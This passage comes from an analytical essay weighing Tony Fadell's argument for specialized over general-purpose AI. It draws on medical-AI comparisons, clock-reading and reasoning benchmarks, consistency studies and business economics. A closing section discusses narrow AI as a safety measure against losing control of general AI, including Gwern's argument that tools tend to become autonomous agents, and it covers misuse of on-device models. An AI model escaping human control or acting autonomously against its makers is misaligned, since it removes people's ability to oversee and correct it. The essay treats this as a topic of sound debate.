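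The source of the questions can't be the whole reason each side won one test. The NYU questions came from a GPT system and Feng and colleagues' questions from OpenEvidence, but Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, where OpenEvidence had done so badly before, and it won there too, by about 14 points on accuracy. The use of AI graders doesn't fully explain the earlier result either, because general-purpose models also generally put OpenEvidence first when Feng and colleagues had them judge the same pairs of answers. Scoring against a checklist may favor different answers than choosing between two, and OpenEvidence may well have improved in the nine months between the tests. I suspect both contributed, but the published data can't settle it.

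These studies can't isolate the effect of specialization either. Both medical products use LLMs and rely heavily on retrieved documents, but TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* notes that the companies don't disclose the underlying models or how they trained them. If OpenEvidence runs on a modified general-purpose model, its win would show the value of good engineering around such a model. Feng and colleagues similarly credit "targeted engineering and customization" for their result, and don't claim that general-purpose models are unsuited to the work.

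Doctors' preferences also don't measure error rates, because a doctor can choose one answer over another when both are correct or both contain the same mistake. OpenEvidence's 25-point lead therefore doesn't mean 25% fewer hallucinations, or any particular reduction.

### What the tests leave out

Fadell's best reply is that these tests mostly measure the quality of answers, while his complaint is about trust. A know-it-all may well give better answers on average than a modest colleague and still deserve less trust.

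UpToDate declined 19% of the doctors' questions in the NYU test, according to Dennstädt, while the general-purpose models declined between 1% and 3%. Refusals earn little credit in ratings for completeness and clarity, even if declining was the right choice. But they are only valuable if the system declines questions it would otherwise get wrong. To check whether UpToDate did that, researchers would have to see the answers it would have given, and the legal study is a reason not to assume that it did.

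The evidence favors Fadell more clearly on checkable sources, which are another part of trust. In Feng and colleagues' study, OpenEvidence's largest lead was in the quality of its sources, at 39 percentage points. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician, told Spichak that OpenEvidence gives better answers than general-purpose models, and mentioned its references and its layout for clinicians. Both features make hallucinations easier to catch, though they don't prevent them.

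Once its product is in use, a company serving one profession can also keep a record of the product's errors, investigate the serious ones and tell customers what it found. Fadell could reasonably argue that this accountability matters more than a few points on an exam. A scribe company could also learn from the corrections doctors make to its drafts, although it would not learn about errors the doctors overlook. None of the studies here measures whether specialized companies do these things better than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so for now the argument is about what such companies could do.

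Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, told Spichak that there is "insufficient evidence" that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. Meanwhile, doctors are deciding for themselves which tools to use. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a medical education research center, uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as drug doses and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on tricky cases.

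## AGI and the choice between general and narrow AI

Fadell also rejects the industry's hope of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) with LLMs. He called the idea "all fucking bullshit" on the Newcomer Podcast in January 2026, and said LLMs were no panacea. AGI usually means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but definitions vary, and Fadell didn't give his own.

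Fadell said that ChatGPT couldn't draw a clock face or tell the time from one, because it "doesn't graphically think", and that it only seemed to reason about chemistry, because it had no basic model of the subject. Humanoid robots could do flips, he argued, but they lacked the sensors, actuators and world models for the jobs people want them to do. He compared them with self-driving cars, which took many years and billions of dollars to arrive and, he said, still cost $300,000 apiece.

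Even if all of this is right, it shows only that LLMs alone won't reach AGI. General-purpose models could still be useful, since a model that misreads clocks may write excellent software. A general-purpose product also doesn't have to rely on its language model for everything. When the podcast's host suggested that a model could pass some questions to other software, Fadell replied "absolutely". ChatGPT with a good chemistry program attached would apparently meet his objection, and it would still be general-purpose.

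### Can they read a clock yet?

The clock claim is the easiest to check. In September 2025 Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a test with 180 analog clock faces, and tried it on eleven models and five people. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly and the best model 13.3%, and that the best model a year later scored 66.7%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives an intermediate figure of 50.1%.

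Fadell's remark was an exaggeration and has become less accurate over time, although a model that misreads one clock in three is still too unreliable to use for reading clocks. The clocks in this test are also unusually hard to read. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* mentions an earlier study in which GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 54.8% on tasks that included clocks and gauges.

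Drawing clocks is even harder. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) tested whether image generators could draw three clocks in one picture, each showing a specified time. The minute hand had to be within five minutes of the target, and the people or models reading the clocks weren't told the specified times. Current generators got all three clocks right in 34% of images. When given a picture of a reference dial, they did so in 75%. This supports Fadell's advice about context more than his advice about narrowness, because the picture more than doubled the success rate of the same general-purpose tools.

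Some systems are built only to read clocks. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) used one, ItsAboutTime, alongside two general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to check computer-generated clocks.

### The record to December 2026

Fadell's broader suggestion that LLMs don't really reason has held up less well. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, a general-purpose model, and "continuing text plausibly" is a poor description of what Claude did. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

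But Lean contains the rules of logic, so the proof also fits the division of labor Fadell recommends. Chemistry has nothing quite like Lean. Software can calculate a good deal about a reaction, but checking the answer often requires an experiment. His complaint about chemistry may therefore hold up longer than a similar one about mathematics would have.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, is another critic of the industry's reliance on LLMs. He has said that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", according to Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar puzzle environments that come without instructions. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3%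 on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The 30-point difference came from the software around the model, and such software may also explain much of OpenEvidence's advantage over general-purpose models.

Language models can now control robots to some extent, too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Judging from his remarks, I think Fadell would have predicted fewer, but a simulation can't refute his complaint about sensors and actuators. The model also failed 39% of the time, which few people would accept in a household robot.

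His case for world models looks strongest for tasks that involve images. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) describes a test of 161 questions about scientific images, with three attempts at each. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 of them, or 64%, even though it could run code and inspect the images closely. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) compared models answering directly with the same models running in an agent loop, where they can take several steps before answering. The loop reduced cases of misidentified people and objects from 181 to 147. But it barely reduced cases where a model treated two things that overlap in an image as lined up in real space, which went from 102 to 101. Extra steps don't help much if the model represents a scene's three-dimensional layout poorly.

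Results on text are different. SimpleBench's makers used to advertise that ordinary people outperformed every model on the test, which covers everyday reasoning and trick questions. They have now crossed that claim out. Their human baseline is 83.7%, based on only nine people, and they had recorded 81.9% for Claude Fable.

### Right once or right every time

Fadell complains that users can't tell when a general-purpose model will fail, and none of these scores quite addresses that. The most relevant evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google study of questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

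The test has 544 questions in groups of four, each with an original question and three close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Given several tries, they could also find the right answers for every group. But when Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants, the average fell to 85.8%. The best model reached 92.4%. Faisal (2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

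Suppose a product's AI assistant gets each step of a job right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent. A person who saw it do any one step would probably be impressed, but it would finish a 20-step job without a mistake only about 54% of the time.

However, the 85.8% isn't an estimate of how often these models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the test concentrates on weak spots. They also didn't test any specialized products. Their results support Fadell's claim that general-purpose models fail unpredictably, but not necessarily his case for specialized AI. The Nest's Auto-Away feature was also inconsistent, even though it had only one simple thing to detect.

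Kelly and colleagues included cheaper, faster models along with the leading ones, and the weakest model was consistently right on fewer than one group in five. This result should worry anyone who, like Fadell, hopes to move AI from data centers to phones. Extra training for a single task might well fix the problem for that task, but a company would have to test whether it did.

### Applications, platforms and coding

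Fadell also argues for specialization on commercial grounds, saying that applications make money and platforms don't. He told the Newcomer Podcast that Windows was the last great platform business, though he allowed that Amazon's and Google's cloud services might also count. He expects the profits from AI to go to companies that own infrastructure or applications. He doesn't expect them to go to companies that only make models, because free models, many of them Chinese, will be close enough in quality.

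OpenAI is Fadell's main example of what not to do. He called its strategy "spray and pray", citing its moves into health and advertising, and said it lost more money with each user it added. He thought Sam Altman was trying to raise so much money, including from governments, that OpenAI would become too big to fail. Fadell has similar doubts about data centers. At ScaleUp:AI, according to Insight Partners, he compared that year's investment in them to Singapore's GDP and put the revenue at about $30 billion. He also predicted that AI agents would have to run closer to the user because people would not pay $200 or $1,000 a month for them.

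The claim about platforms seems too strong, especially from someone who helped create the iPhone. Apple makes a lot of money from other developers' applications in its app store. The podcast's host raised another good objection, that a general-purpose assistant is itself an application that improves as it learns about its user. Fadell answered that Google and Apple know much more about their users than OpenAI does. That may be true, but it's an argument about which company will win. He expects Google to win, and Google's main AI product is Gemini, a general-purpose model.

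Fadell's praise for Anthropic raises the same difficulty. He said the company was becoming "a real business" by concentrating on coding, which suits an LLM because coding is "so language focused". After years away from coding, he had started using Claude to write code, although he found Claude confusing to install.

This is good evidence for focusing a company, but much weaker evidence for narrowing a model, because Claude also answers medical questions and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic has put a lot of work into making Claude good at code, and the coding product has its own tools and limits, but it still runs on a general-purpose model.

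Ease of checking probably explains more of AI's success at coding than language does. Law relies on language at least as much as programming does, yet the legal research tools in the 2024 study hallucinated often. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, whereas a lawyer has to read the cases. Fadell's point about measuring errors applies here.

### Who else favors specialization

Fadell's doubts about LLMs are fairly common among researchers. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers LLMs a dead end and left Meta to build world models at a startup called AMI, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. AsiaOne's *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026) reports that Louis Castricato gave up on LLMs after studying them for more than seven years. He complained that fundamental research on them was over and "Now it's just applications." Fadell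 would presumably consider the applications more useful.

LeCun also co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AGI is a poor goal because humans aren't truly general either, and that AI should instead aim to exceed people at particular tasks. But the systems it proposes would be able to learn new tasks as needed, unlike a thermostat, so they are specialized in a much more flexible way than Fadell's first examples.

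His later idea of layering many models is closer to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA. They argue that AI agents spend most of their time on a few repetitive jobs, such as filling in a form or choosing which program to run, and that a small model can learn to do these well at a fraction of the cost. The agent would then use a large general-purpose model only when it needs broader ability.

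The best-known opposing argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech and vision. In each case, researchers tried to build in human knowledge of the subject, but general methods that exploited growing computing power eventually worked better. This is a problem for Fadell's hope of a model that contains the actual rules of chemistry, if people have to write those rules by hand.

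Sutton's lesson is less of a problem for single-task AI because it concerns how a system learns, not how many tasks the system does. A program that learns to play only Go, by playing itself millions of times, is extremely narrow and still follows the lesson fully. Smartex's fabric inspector, which learned from examples, could also be consistent with it.

Forecasts of AGI further challenge Fadell's position. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a less demanding standard, "Minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. In November, Legg put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg.

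Both work for a company that is trying to build AGI, so it is reasonable to discount their forecasts somewhat. But the forecasts don't contradict what Fadell said about LLMs. On the podcast he praised Hassabis for saying that LLMs aren't the whole answer and that more is to come. AGI could arrive soon and combine several kinds of model. Fadell would then be right about the design but wrong about how long people would need his advice to "creep into it".

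### Narrow AI as a safety measure

Others favor narrow AI because they fear losing control of general AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the researcher Eric Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services, in which many systems would each do a limited job. Together they could do anything a superintelligent AI could, including developing new services, but no single system would need broad goals of its own. The physicist Anthony Aguirre goes further in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), arguing that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. Aguirre wants governments to prevent that combination, partly by limiting computing power, and developers to build powerful tools instead.

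The writer Gwern Branwen had already set out the main objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, so a trading program that recommends trades will lose to one that makes them. Its owner therefore has a strong incentive to remove the person. Gwern adds that agents also learn better, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. If this is right, a world of narrow tools won't last unless rules preserve it.

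Fadell's own plans illustrate the problem. The devices in his federation are fairly narrow, rather like Drexler's services, but a background agent coordinates them, and he imagines agents that arrange meetings and deal with the owner's bank. Each device might be easy to understand while the whole system acts for its owner across most of daily life.

He worries less about loss of control, though, than about companies that put their brands behind products they can't vouch for. Lenny's Newsletter lists "cognitive surrender to AI" as the biggest risk he sees for people who build products. At ScaleUp:AI he described "therapy loops", in which an agreeable chatbot tells troubled users what they want to hear. These are serious concerns about how products affect people, but they don't involve an AI acting against its makers' wishes.

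The difference would matter if general-purpose models became completely reliable. Fadell would have little to object to, and he could have the assistant from *Her* that he says everyone wants. Aguirre would be more worried, because people would find it easier to trust a reliable general system with autonomy.

Fadell raises one danger beyond bad products. At ScaleUp:AI, he warned that small open-source models can run on a phone, that "any non-state actor" can get them, and that regulation can't prevent this. Insight Partners' summary of the talk mentions bioweapons as an example.

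Specialization doesn't help against misuse and could make it worse. A model that predicts which molecules will bind to a protein is very narrow, but somebody could use it to look for a poison as easily as a drug. Running AI on people's own devices, which Fadell recommends for privacy and cost, also removes a safeguard. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off an account, but it can't do either once the model is on someone's phone. Fadell was more hopeful about governing quantum computers, because their high price still makes them possible to track.
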